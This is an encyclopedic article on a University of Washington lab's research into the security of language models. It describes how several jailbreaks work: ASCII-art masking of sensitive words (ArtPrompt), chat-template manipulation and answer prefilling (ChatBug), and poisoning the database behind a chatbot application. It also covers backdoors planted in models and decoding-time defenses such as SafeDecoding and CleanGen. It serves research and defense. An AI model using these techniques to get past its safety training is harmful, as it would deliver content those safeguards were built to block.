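# Radha Poovendran's Network Security Lab and its research on the security of language models

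## From network security to language models, up to 2023

Radha Poovendran is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle and the founding director of its Network Security Lab. He spent most of his career on the security of wireless networks and computer-controlled machines. Since 2023, he and his students have also published a series of papers on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these papers describe attacks that make a model misbehave, some propose defenses that work while a model generates text, and some test how safely models behave.

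The group's background in security engineering shaped its research on language models. Each of the three 2023 papers below describes an attacker before describing a method.

### Wireless networks and backdoored classifiers

The University of Washington lists Poovendran's fields as wireless and sensor network security, adversarial modeling, privacy in public wireless networks, and the security of cyber-physical systems, such as cars and power grids, in which software controls physical parts. He co-edited a book on how wireless sensors can determine their locations and agree on the time while an attacker interferes. His projects include one on advanced persistent threats, in which a skilled intruder stays hidden inside a network for a long time. The older work has continued alongside the new. For 2023, a list of joint papers kept by Bhaskar Ramasubramanian, a former postdoc of the lab, includes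 a scheme for authenticating 5G base stations and a system that uses language-processing methods to detect intrusions on a car's internal network.

Adversarial modeling means describing what an attacker wants, knows and can do, precisely enough to reason about. Security researchers call this description a threat model. A defense can only be judged relative to a threat model, because a lock that stops a passer-by won't stop someone with a copy of the key.

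The lab moved into machine learning by studying backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model or its input and that appears only when a chosen trigger (a word, a phrase, a visual pattern) is present. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but identify one with a small sticker as a speed limit sign. The danger grew once people began to download models that others had trained.

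Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *MDTD*, built a detector for that situation that screens each input on arrival without needing to know the trigger. Pushing a triggered input into a different class usually takes more added noise than pushing a clean one, so the detector estimates the noise required and rejects outliers. Counting the best of its three versions, it outscored four other detectors on 20 of 30 combinations of image dataset and trigger. An attacker who knew the method could retrain the model to evade detection more often, but this pushed accuracy on ordinary inputs below 50 percent, too low for the model to attract users.

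In federated learning, many participants train one shared model without handing over their data, and a few dishonest participants can plant a backdoor in it. Jia, Yuan and colleagues designed *FedGame* (2023) to defend against this, treating the problem as a game in which the attacker and the server adapt to each other. The server reconstructs the likely trigger, tests each participant's model on it, and gives less weight to models that respond as the attacker would want. In one standard test, the attack succeeded less than 13 percent of the time, compared with more than 95 percent under the rival defenses. They also proved that the attacked model stays close to a clean one, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, which deep neural networks generally lack.

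### How a language model writes, and how it goes wrong

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" might get 95 percent, with thousands of others sharing the rest. A separate step, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose a token. The simplest rule takes the most probable one. Other rules draw at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

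Two features of this process matter for security. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document a program has looked up all reach the model as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the mechanism forces the model to treat some of them as instructions and the rest as information. The model also generates its answer one token at a time, so a defender can intervene before a harmful answer is complete. SafeDecoding and CleanGen, two of the lab's 2024 defenses, work this way.

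A model trained only to continue text will continue a request for bomb-making instructions about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add safety training, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. They typically show the model examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. This training makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests but does not give it a fixed rule, so an unusual input can make it likely to comply again.

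A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. Unlike a backdoor, which someone must plant beforehand, a jailbreak needs only the right wording, so anyone with access to a chatbot can try one. Researchers usually measure both kinds of attack by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended output. Papers differ, sometimes widely, in how they judge success.

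### The people

Three of Poovendran's doctoral students are first authors of most of the language model papers. Fengqing Jiang, a PhD candidate, started at Washington in 2022 and has also been a research intern with Apple's Foundation Model team since April 2026, according to Jiang's home page. Zhangchen Xu is on leave from the PhD to build a startup, according to Xu's personal page, where Xu sorts the safety papers into two groups, one on emerging threats and one on defenses that work while a model is running. Yuetai Li arrived later and was a second-year student in the lab in about 2025, according to Li's page.

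Luyao Niu, who appears on nearly all the papers, was a postdoc in the lab and is still at Washington, where the students now call him professor. His background is close to Poovendran's. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists safe AI, robust control and the resilience of cyber systems as his three areas, with game theory among the tools. Ramasubramanian was a postdoc from 2018 to 2021 and then moved to Western Washington University, where he became an associate professor in 2025. Bill Yuchen Lin, also at Washington, joined as a coauthor in 2024.

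Most of the outside collaborators work in machine learning security. Bo Li is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Zhen Xiang, who was also at Illinois, is now at the University of Georgia. The Washington group wrote BadChain with Li and Xiang. BadChain, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, studies backdoors in prompts that lead a language model through step-by-step reasoning. Jinyuan Jia, the first author of FedGame, spent May and June 2023 at Washington as a visiting researcher hosted by Poovendran, according to Jia's home page. By November, Jia was at Pennsylvania State University.

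### The ACTION institute

In the same months, Poovendran took on a role in a much larger program, the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION). The institute, which includes twelve universities, started on June 1, 2023, with $20 million over five years from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM. UW ECE's announcement, *Professor Radha Poovendran to be UW lead for NSF-funded ACTION Institute* (2023), names Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara, as director and Poovendran, a former chair of UW ECE, as head of the Washington team. Poovendran also sits on the institute's executive committee.

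The ACTION institute aims to build AI agents that defend computer networks. Working with human experts, the agents would look for weaknesses, detect intrusions, work out who is behind them and plan the response. The lab's language model papers also combine AI and security, but they are about the security of the models themselves.

The ACTION Institute's work overlaps with the lab's in places. One of the institute's stated research lines is to protect its own security agents from tampering and evasion, a problem the lab studies in another setting. Jiang has served on ACTION's student advisory board since 2023, and the institute presented press coverage of the lab's ArtPrompt jailbreak as its own news.

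In his remarks at the launch, Poovendran discussed AI as a tool for network defenders. He and his Washington colleague Sewoong Oh were to model the contest between security agents and attackers, including cases where the defender knows little about how the attacker behaves. He told UW ECE that this would give the agents "a powerful mechanism for reasoning about adversarial engagement" and help both the agents and humans fend off complex attacks. He also said that, over the long term, the work of the National Science Foundation's whole network of AI institutes "will greatly benefit our nation and people from all walks of life". He did not mention jailbreaks, backdoors in language models or the wider risks of advanced AI.

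### An application in the middle

The lab's first full treatment of language model security came out in November 2023. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, by Jiang, Xu and colleagues, examines the now common practice of using a language model through a third party's product, such as a shopping site's chatbot. When a user asks a question, the application looks up relevant facts in its database, combines them with the question into a longer prompt and sends it to the model. The model's answer passes back through the application, which may edit it before the user sees it.

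Network security researchers will recognize this arrangement, in which two parties communicate through a middleman they cannot check. The model's provider cannot see the user's original question, and the user cannot see the model's original answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the user and the provider are honest and that the attacker sits between them. An insider, either a dishonest developer or an intruder who has taken over the application, can rewrite messages in both directions. An outsider can only poison the database, and relies on an honest application to pass the poisoned data along. Either attacker wants the user to receive an answer with a chosen slant, for instance that bananas are better than pears.

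The researchers tested a shopping chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking it about fruits, drinks, food, snacks and books. Without an attack, the models favored one product over another in at most 2 percent of answers. When an insider added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives a model, human judges found the intended bias in 97 percent of GPT-3.5's answers and all of GPT-4's. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 as a judge, and it counted fewer successes than the human judges for every bias attack. For one attack on GPT-4, in which the insider tampered with the user's question, the human judges found the bias in 99 percent of answers and GPT-3.5 found it in 67 percent.

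The outsider was nearly as successful at getting toxic answers. On GPT-4, openly toxic poison worked in 88 percent of attempts, and poison that was toxic only by implication worked every time. Jiang and colleagues attributed the difference to OpenAI's safeguards, which caught some of the openly toxic poison but missed the implicit kind.

The malicious system prompt affected GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 is the stronger model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 81 percent of GPT-4's answers truthful under a neutral system prompt and 12 percent under a malicious one. GPT-3.5 fell from 70 to 27 percent. A likely reason is that GPT-4 follows instructions more closely, including malicious ones.

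### Signatures and a second opinion

Jiang and colleagues then list four properties that a safe application should have. Integrity means nobody can improperly alter the user's or the model's messages. Source identification means each end can verify who sent a message. Attack detectability means attacks can be detected with high accuracy, and utility preservation means the application stays useful. The first two properties come from classical network security.

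So does half of the defense, a program called Shield that would sit beside the model provider's existing interface. The user's software signs each question. It computes a hash H(m), a short fingerprint of the message m, and then the digital signature σ = H(m)^a mod n, where a is a private number that only the signer has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public number b, chosen so that σ^b mod n gives back H(m). If the application changes even one letter of the question, the fingerprint no longer matches.

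Shield now has two texts, the user's authenticated question and the longer prompt from the application. It sends both to the language model to check whether the application has added anything biased, toxic, false or invasive of privacy. If the model finds nothing, Shield submits the application's prompt; otherwise it submits only the user's question. Shield then compares the model's raw answer with the application's edited version in the same way, and signs whichever version it approves so that the user can check it.

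Jiang and colleagues call the defense provably secure, but their proof establishes only the first two properties, on the standard assumption that attackers cannot forge signatures of this type. An attacker who poisons the database leaves the user's question unchanged, so the signature stays valid. Honest applications are also built to add text, and Shield relies on the language model to distinguish their additions from malicious ones by judging what the text means. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the defense works against these attacks.

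The figures below, from Jiang and colleagues, show the success of each attack without Shield, as judged by humans, and the share of attacks that Shield detected.

| Attack | Success, GPT-3.5 | Success, GPT-4 | Detected, GPT-3.5 | Detected, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, through the user's question | 62% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Bias, through the system prompt | 97% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Bias, through the returned answer | 83% | 80% | 71% | 99% |
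| Toxicity, openly poisoned database | 78% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity, subtly poisoned database | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Toxicity, through the system prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shield's results are strong with GPT-4 as the judge, but weaker where the judge needs outside knowledge. Shield caught 80 percent of disinformation attacks with GPT-4 and 56 percent with GPT-3.5, and the researchers concede that language models are not always reliable judges of fact. It caught 100 percent of attempts to extract private information with GPT-4 and 36 percent with GPT-3.5. A simpler defense, which blocks any answer that Google's Perspective toxicity scorer rates above a threshold, did worse overall. At a mid-range threshold, it caught none of the subtle database attacks on GPT-4.

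There are reasons to discount the numbers somewhat. The researchers tested Shield with the same attacks they had used on the undefended chatbot. An attacker who knew about Shield could address the judge directly, because the judge has to read the attacker's text to assess it. The tests of MDTD and FedGame had both included attackers who adapted to the defense. Each of Shield's detection prompts also names the harm to look for, such as bias or toxicity, which seems at odds with the claim that the defense works whatever the attacker's goal. False alarms may be hard to see in the usefulness scores (94 to 100 percent without an attack), since a user whose application Shield wrongly overrules still gets an answer, but without the shop's own information.

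Model providers would also have to install Shield, and users would need software that holds keys and signs messages. Even then, Shield would protect users and models only from attacks by intermediaries. Jiang and colleagues left defenses against malicious users and maliciously trained models for later work.

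## What the 2024 attack studies found wrong with safety training

In 2024 the lab turned from applications built around a language model to the model's own safety training. It released two jailbreak papers, ArtPrompt in February and ChatBug in June. ChatBug later appeared at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Each paper identifies an assumption developers make when they train a model to refuse harmful requests, and measures what happens when a user violates it.

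### Words drawn as pictures

People on internet forums sometimes make ASCII art, which is pictures built from letters, symbols and spaces. A person can read a word drawn this way, although its characters spell nothing. In the paper that introduced ArtPrompt, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that developers overlooked this kind of meaning. The examples in safety training carry their meaning through ordinary words, so a model learns to refuse harmful requests written that way. If a sensitive word appears as a picture instead, the model may not refuse, but it may still guess the word from the rest of the sentence.

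The researchers first measured how well models read such pictures. One part of their benchmark has 8,424 single letters and digits in 234 fonts, and the other has 8,000 sequences of two to four characters. The best model, GPT-4, identified 25.19 percent of the single characters and 3.26 percent of the sequences. The smallest Llama 2 model identified 1.01 percent of the single characters. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped the models only slightly. The paper gives no human score, but *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites a 2023 test of reasoning about ASCII art on which people scored 94 percent and language models 8 percent.

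A second score, which gives partial credit, is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 reads about half of the characters in a sequence. Four in five sequences have only two characters, so a model that almost never gets a whole sequence right cannot average more than about 53.8 percent under the paper's formula. The paper reports 54.39 percent for one version of GPT-3.5, which is above that maximum.

The researchers tested ArtPrompt on five models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. ArtPrompt succeeded in 52 percent of cases on average, ranging from 20 percent on Llama 2 to 78 percent on GPT-3.5. The next best method, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded in 28 percent of cases, and plain requests succeeded in 1 percent.

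The 52 percent figure is for a version of ArtPrompt that could freely choose its font, which may have given it several tries at each request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how extra tries raise a success rate. If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1 percent chance per attempt becomes about 60 percent over 90 attempts. Limited to its single best font, ArtPrompt averaged 36 percent, still ahead of its rivals.

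Existing defenses did not help much. The best of the three that the researchers tried used GPT-3.5 to reword each request before it reached the model, which lowered the attack's average success rate from 52 to 39 percent.

### Is poor reading the cause?

If models comply because they can't read the picture, training them to read such pictures should make the attack less effective. Jiang and colleagues tested this by retraining GPT-3.5 on 60 percent of the single-character pictures. Its accuracy on the remaining pictures rose from 10.26 to 71.54 percent. The share of its responses to ArtPrompt that received the top harm rating changed much less, falling from 72 to 64 percent, or from 36 of the 50 requests to 32. They take this as a sign that such training could reduce the weakness, but a difference of four responses is weak evidence.

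Other results in the paper also count against poor reading as the main cause. Fonts that were harder for the models to read lowered the attack's average success rate from 52 to 38 percent. Llama 2 was by far the worst at reading and also the hardest model to jailbreak. In a sample response in the paper, GPT-4 correctly works out the hidden word, writes it in full and complies anyway.

A better explanation for these results is that a model gives a harmful answer only if it understands the request well enough to act on it but fails to connect it with the requests it has learned to refuse. Retraining a model to read isolated letters and digits improves its understanding but doesn't teach it to make that connection, because the data contains nothing harmful to refuse.

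Jiang and colleagues' broader claim, that safety training covers only ordinary wording, may still be right, but their experiment doesn't really test it. A direct test would add pictures made of text characters, paired with refusals, to the safety training. The researchers suggest using such text in both early training and safety training, but leave this for later work.

Newer models have since replaced all five. When Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested ArtPrompt on eleven newer models in *SoK*, its average success rate was lower. This was partly because some models could not make out the disguised request, so the lower rate does not by itself show that the newer models are safer.

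### A conversation format that users can ignore

Developers train chat models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends and whether the user or the model is speaking. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ChatBug* that only the model has to follow the template, so a user with access to the raw token stream can ignore it. This is an old kind of security problem, in which control signals and user data share one channel.

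The researchers departed from the format in some tests by altering the markers and in others by running the user's text over into the space reserved for the model's answer. They tried eight models, four open and four closed, on all 520 AdvBench requests. In the normal format, most of the models almost never gave a harmful answer. In the most effective test outside that format, the most resistant model gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests, and four others did so for more than nine in ten. Llama 3 gave no harmful answers in the normal format but was among the most vulnerable models outside it.

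These figures come from Llama Guard 2, a model that flags harmful text. The researchers also used an older method, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the two methods' results can differ widely. When the researchers ran ArtPrompt on Llama 2, its success rate was 73 percent by the older method and about 6 percent by Llama Guard. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0 percent of the time by phrase matching, but only 2.7 percent when a model judged the content. Many of the responses they inspected had merely translated the request back into English.

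The template explains how a user can reach the model's side of the conversation better than it explains why the model then complies. A system built to continue text tends to continue an answer that already seems to be under way, whatever markers surround it. Safety training that mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer would not change that. Some changes of format also made little difference. Llama 3 still refused nearly everything when given a template designed for another model, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another.

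Later work supports a link between format and refusal. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that training models to imitate another model's harmless answers weakened their refusals more when the answers came in a chat template. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) finds that several existing defenses still rely on a consistent template and can become much weaker when it changes.

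### The cost of a repair

The researchers tried to repair Vicuna, the open model with the highest average attack success rate. Two of four attacks still worked most of the time when the model was given a standing reminder to behave responsibly, and SafeDecoding, the lab's own defense, was not enough either. Adversarial training, which trains the model on examples of the attacks, each paired with a refusal, worked much better. The researchers used 60 percent of the harmful requests for training and kept the rest for testing.

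They measured the loss of helpfulness with MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. The table shows their results, including those from an appendix in which they mixed harmless examples into the training data. Success rates are based on Llama Guard's judgments, and each range runs from the least to the most successful of the four attacks.

| Training given to Vicuna | Attack success | MT-Bench |
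|---|---|---|
| None | 38–89% | 6.28 |
| Attack examples, 5 passes | 3–33% | 6.15 |
| Attack examples, 20 passes | 0–6% | 6.02 |
| Mixed, "20%" setting, 5 passes | 0–80% | 5.37 |
| Mixed, "80%" setting, 5 passes | 0–33% | 6.36 |
| Mixed, "80%" setting, 20 passes | 1–66% | 5.26 |

Twenty passes through the attack examples nearly closed the gap but lowered helpfulness by 0.26 points. Jiang and colleagues call this loss significant and say developers will have to balance safety against helpfulness.

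The appendix makes the trade-off look less firm. Training on one mixture left Vicuna slightly more helpful than before any repair, and at least as resistant to all four attacks as five passes through the attack examples alone. Another mixture left it less helpful than those five passes did, and less resistant to three of the four attacks. Neither result fits a simple trade-off. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the training settings, and the paper is inconsistent about whether "20%" and "80%" refer to the harmless examples or the attack examples. The experiment tested Vicuna on new requests but used types of attack it had already seen in training, so it can't show how the repaired model would handle an unfamiliar type.

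Companies that run closed models can also control the format themselves. According to the paper, OpenAI's own interface already stopped users from altering the template, while some other services allowed it. The researchers expect that filters that check questions or answers would also work, but they did not test one, and they note that filters can cause delays and false alarms. Whoever runs an open model controls the whole stream and can switch off any filter.

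Newer models have also replaced the eight in the study. However, in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found a closely related weakness in every recent open model they tested.

### Why the group publishes its attacks

In both papers, the researchers include an ethics statement, concede that malicious users could exploit the findings, and say they will release their code and prompts. They hope the release will help red teams, people who attack a system to find its flaws before others do. In the ChatBug paper, they also promise to inform service providers and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, and to report the weakness through CVE, a public catalog of known flaws.

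This resembles the custom in computer security, where researchers often tell a vendor about a flaw and allow time for a fix before publishing. The custom fits language models less well than ordinary software, which a company can usually patch. The best available fix for ChatBug was retraining, which had unpredictable side effects, and nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Neither statement mentions waiting for a fix, and neither paper estimates how much misuse a release might add.

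In the group's favor, other researchers had already published several of the attacks that ChatBug covers with one explanation, so describing them again gave attackers little new information. ArtPrompt was new, but its release has had at least some of the intended benefit. Hong and colleagues included it in their comparison of twenty attacks, for which they gave priority to methods with public code.

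## Defenses that act while the model writes, 2024

The lab's two main defenses of 2024, SafeDecoding and CleanGen, work at the decoding step. Each leaves the protected model unchanged, runs a second model beside it and looks for tokens to which the two assign different probabilities. SafeDecoding uses these differences to stop jailbreaks, and CleanGen uses them to stop backdoors.

### How SafeDecoding works

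Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) began *SafeDecoding* by examining the token probabilities of models under attack. In one example, a jailbreak made "Sure" by far the most probable first token of Vicuna's answer, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still near the top of the list. A defense could therefore restore the refusal by reweighting tokens that the model already ranked highly, without knowing what the attacker wanted.

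The researchers train an expert model, a copy of the protected model with extra training in refusing, to find out which tokens lead to a refusal. They give the protected model 36 harmful queries, twice each, from 18 categories such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. They then use GPT-4 to select the answers that clearly refuse, and train the copy on those in less than a minute. They avoid ready-made training sets because these could change the expert's style. The two models would then tend to begin their answers with different words, and combining the models could produce ungrammatical text.

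When a question arrives, both models rank the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding takes the top k tokens from each list and raises k until at least five tokens appear in both. Each token x in this shared pool then gets a new value:

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the expert's influence. The formula gives p when α = 0 and p′ when α = 1. The researchers use α = 3, which moves each probability past the expert's and so exaggerates every difference between the two models.

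Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "I" a probability of 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.1 and 0.6. The new value for "Sure" is 0.7 + 3(0.1 − 0.7) = −1.1, and for "I" it is 0.1 + 3(0.6 − 0.1) = 1.6. Neither is a valid probability, and dividing each by their sum doesn't fix this, since it gives −2.2 and 3.2. Xu and colleagues say only that they normalize the values to sum to 1. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) gives softmax as an example of this step. Softmax turns any set of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, here about 94 percent for "I" and 6 percent for "Sure". Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments, which would pick "I" with or without softmax because it has the highest value.

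On a harmless question, the two models should mostly agree, so the formula changes little. SafeDecoding also applies the formula only to the first two tokens, then lets the original model write the rest. The opening matters most because earlier research had found that getting a model to start with an agreeable phrase is usually enough to jailbreak it. Stopping early also limits the influence of the expert, which refused harmless requests as well and so scored 3.46 out of 10 on its own on MT-Bench, the conversation test, against 6.70 for the original Vicuna.

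### Results on six attacks

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models against six attacks. GCG adds a string of odd characters, found by automated search, to the request. AutoDAN generates jailbreak prompts by mutating and recombining existing ones, and PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt repeatedly. DeepInception hides the request in a story within a story, SAP30 is a set of partly machine-written prompts, and the sixth attack uses jailbreak templates from the internet. The table gives attack success rates.

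| Attack | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Llama 2, no defense | Llama 2, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Internet templates | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The defense slightly lowered MT-Bench scores, from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2. It also slightly increased generation time, by 7 percent on Vicuna and 3 percent on Llama 2.

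None of the six rival defenses did as well as SafeDecoding on both safety and helpfulness. A filter that looks for improbable text stopped GCG completely on Vicuna, slightly better than SafeDecoding did, but it did nothing against the other five attacks. Showing Llama 2 an example of a refusal before each question stopped all six attacks, but the model's MT-Bench score dropped to 3.96. When Llama 2 had to check its own answers for harm, its score dropped to 1.31, probably because it flagged so many harmless answers.

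SafeDecoding was much weaker on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without the usual safety restrictions. DeepInception still succeeded every time, and SAP30 in 65 percent of cases, down from 89 percent. This fits the original observation, since SafeDecoding can only promote refusals that the model already ranks fairly high. The researchers had to give Dolphin special instructions to collect refusals for training its expert.

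### Refusals that don't last

The success rates above come from searching each response for stock refusal phrases, the same method that gave misleading results in some of the jailbreak studies. It is especially unreliable for SafeDecoding, because the defense works by making the model begin with such a phrase. A response that apologizes and then answers anyway counts as a successful defense.

Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. Their example comes from Guanaco, another open model, under the DeepInception attack. Measured by phrase matching, that attack succeeded only 2 percent of the time against the defended Guanaco, but GPT-4's average harm rating was 2.54 out of 5, where 1 means no harm. The two measures agree better on Vicuna, where average harm scores were between 1.08 and 1.44, so those results are more convincing.

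An attacker who knows about the defense could try to cause such reversals on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that SafeDecoding may lead to new attacks designed to get around it. They propose to study random settings for α and for the number of protected tokens, but they test neither. Randomizing α would probably achieve little, because the defense worked about equally well at any value from 3 up. Randomizing the number of protected tokens would hide where normal decoding resumes, but an attack that lets the model refuse and then changes its course may not need that information.

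Writing the opening of the model's answer can be an even simpler attack. Some of the ChatBug attacks do this, and SafeDecoding did not adequately stop them. Jiang and colleagues found that the probability of a harmful answer rose as the attacker supplied more tokens, up to nine.

Wang and colleagues tested this weakness directly by supplying the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model was already past the start, which is the part SafeDecoding protects. With 20 tokens, the attack succeeded 34.2 percent of the time on an undefended Llama 2 and 34.6 percent with SafeDecoding. On Vicuna, it succeeded 68.8 percent of the time with or without SafeDecoding.

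They also found larger side effects than the original paper did. Llama 2's rate of wrongful refusals on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 20.0 to 28.4 percent, as judged by a language model, and Vicuna's score on school math problems fell from 24.6 to 15.5 percent. They were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for faults, but they also reported that SafeDecoding did slightly better than their own method on Vicuna against GCG, PAIR and DeepInception.

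### CleanGen and the suspicious token

People who download a model usually can't inspect its training data, and an attacker who poisons a small part of that data can plant a backdoor. Unlike a backdoored classifier, which can only choose from a fixed list of labels, a backdoored chat model can express the attacker's message in too many ways for a defender to list. In *CLEANGEN*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the message.

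When the trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's tokens very high probabilities, and a model without that backdoor does not. CleanGen therefore uses a second model, the reference model, to check each token proposed by the model it protects, the target model. The token's suspicion score is the target's probability for it divided by the reference's. If the score reaches 20, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model to choose another.

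For example, if the target assigns a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference assigns it 0.02, the score is 40 and CleanGen replaces the token. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 3 and the token stays. A high probability alone is not suspicious, because grammar often leaves only one sensible next word. Since no probability can exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference assigns a probability above 5 percent.

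CleanGen checks tokens in batches of four, because checking them one by one would nearly double the running time. The target model writes four tokens, and the reference model scores all four in a single pass. If the third is suspicious, CleanGen keeps the first two, replaces the third and has the target model continue from there. Larger batches need fewer checks but discard more tokens when one fails.

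Li and colleagues describe this trade-off with a formula. If each token has a chance q of replacement and the batch size is k, a round takes k passes through the target and one through the reference. It yields (1 − (1 − q)^k)/q usable tokens on average. The time per token, relative to normal decoding, is therefore:

(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)^k)

For the measured value of q, 0.089, the formula gives 2.00 for batches of one, 1.43 for batches of four and 2.21 for batches of twenty. The measured averages were lower, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93, but batches of four were best in both cases.

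The researchers tested CleanGen on five backdoors. One made a model insert mentions of McDonald's into its answers. For example, an explanation of polygons ended with the company's golden arches. They compared CleanGen with five simpler defenses, including fine-tuning (more training on clean data), pruning (deleting some of the model's internal connections) and fine-pruning, which does both. In the table, helpfulness is the score for the first turn of MT-Bench.

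| What the backdoor causes | Success, no defense | Success, best simpler defense | Success, CleanGen | Helpfulness, simpler defense | Helpfulness, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative remarks about Joe Biden | 35% | 9% (pruning) | 2% | 3.20 | 5.11 |
| An unwanted line in Python code | 45% | 0% (pruning) | 0% | 2.90 | 5.14 |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 0% (fine-tuning) | 0% | 6.15 | 6.09 |
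| Harmful answers, over two turns | 65% | 2% (fine-pruning) | 2% | 4.70 | 6.30 |
| Harmful answers, in one turn | 77% | 11% (fine-pruning) | 3% | 4.03 | 5.77 |

A simpler defense matched CleanGen's success rate on three of the five backdoors. In two of those cases it badly damaged the model, but fine-tuning removed the McDonald's backdoor without reducing helpfulness or speed. Fine-tuning also cut the last backdoor's success rate to 12 percent while keeping helpfulness at 5.79. CleanGen's advantage is that it worked on all five and never lowered helpfulness by more than 0.04 points.

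### Two kinds of second model

SafeDecoding's expert model only needs to be good at refusing. It can be bad at everything else because it influences just two tokens. But it must closely resemble the protected model, or the two models' lists of likely tokens won't overlap usefully.

CleanGen's reference model must be able to write sensible text of any kind, since it may supply a token anywhere in the answer. It must also use the same tokens as the target model. Li and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a model clean, so they require only that the same attacker has not compromised both models. In their tests, reference models with a different backdoor still kept attack success at 5 percent or below.

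CleanGen fails if both models have learned from the same poisoned data. If they gave the attacker's token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, its score would be about 1.1 and it would pass. The researchers state this limitation and did not test it. It could easily arise in practice, because developers often train different models on the same public datasets.

A weak reference model could also lead CleanGen to replace correct tokens. For example, a strong target might give the correct answer to a hard problem a probability of 0.95, while the reference gives it 0.03. The paper describes the reference as less capable than the target, but the reference models in the tests were at least as large as the targets. Helpfulness fell little in those tests, but it may fall more when a large target is paired with a small reference.

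SafeDecoding acts on the first few words of a response because a jailbreak usually succeeds or fails there, when the model either agrees or refuses. A backdoor's message can appear anywhere, such as in the middle of a program or at the end of a geometry lesson, so CleanGen has to check every token. This makes it slower, increasing generation time by an average of 30 percent. SafeDecoding is meant for operators who trust their model but may face hostile users, while CleanGen is meant for honest users whose model somebody else may have corrupted.

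### Later defenses and attackers who adapt

Later researchers have tried to extend protection beyond the opening of an answer. The expert in Wang and colleagues' method is a small model trained to return to a refusal even after a harmful start. It also speeds up the writing through speculative sampling, in which the small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. On a harmful request, the small model tends to draft a refusal that the large model rejects. When the large model accepts few of the drafted tokens, the method adds the small model's top tokens to the pool of candidates, even if the large model ranks them low.

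This defense cut attack success from 34 to 6 percent on Llama 2 and from 69 to 10 percent on Vicuna in attacks that supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Generation took 8 to 29 percent less time than with no defense. However, the math score of a larger Llama 2 model fell from 32.3 to 26.5 percent.

Other methods check the text as the model generates it. *Root Defense Strategies* (2025) describes correcting harmful output step by step instead of refusing outright. *SafeSpec* (2026) adds safety checks to speculative sampling and tries several continuations to find a safe one.

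Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, uses this tendency to detect harmful answers as the model writes them. At a random fifth of the steps, it temporarily adds "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures how likely a lightly retrained copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the typical probability for each token of that phrase exceeds about 14 percent, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a refusal.

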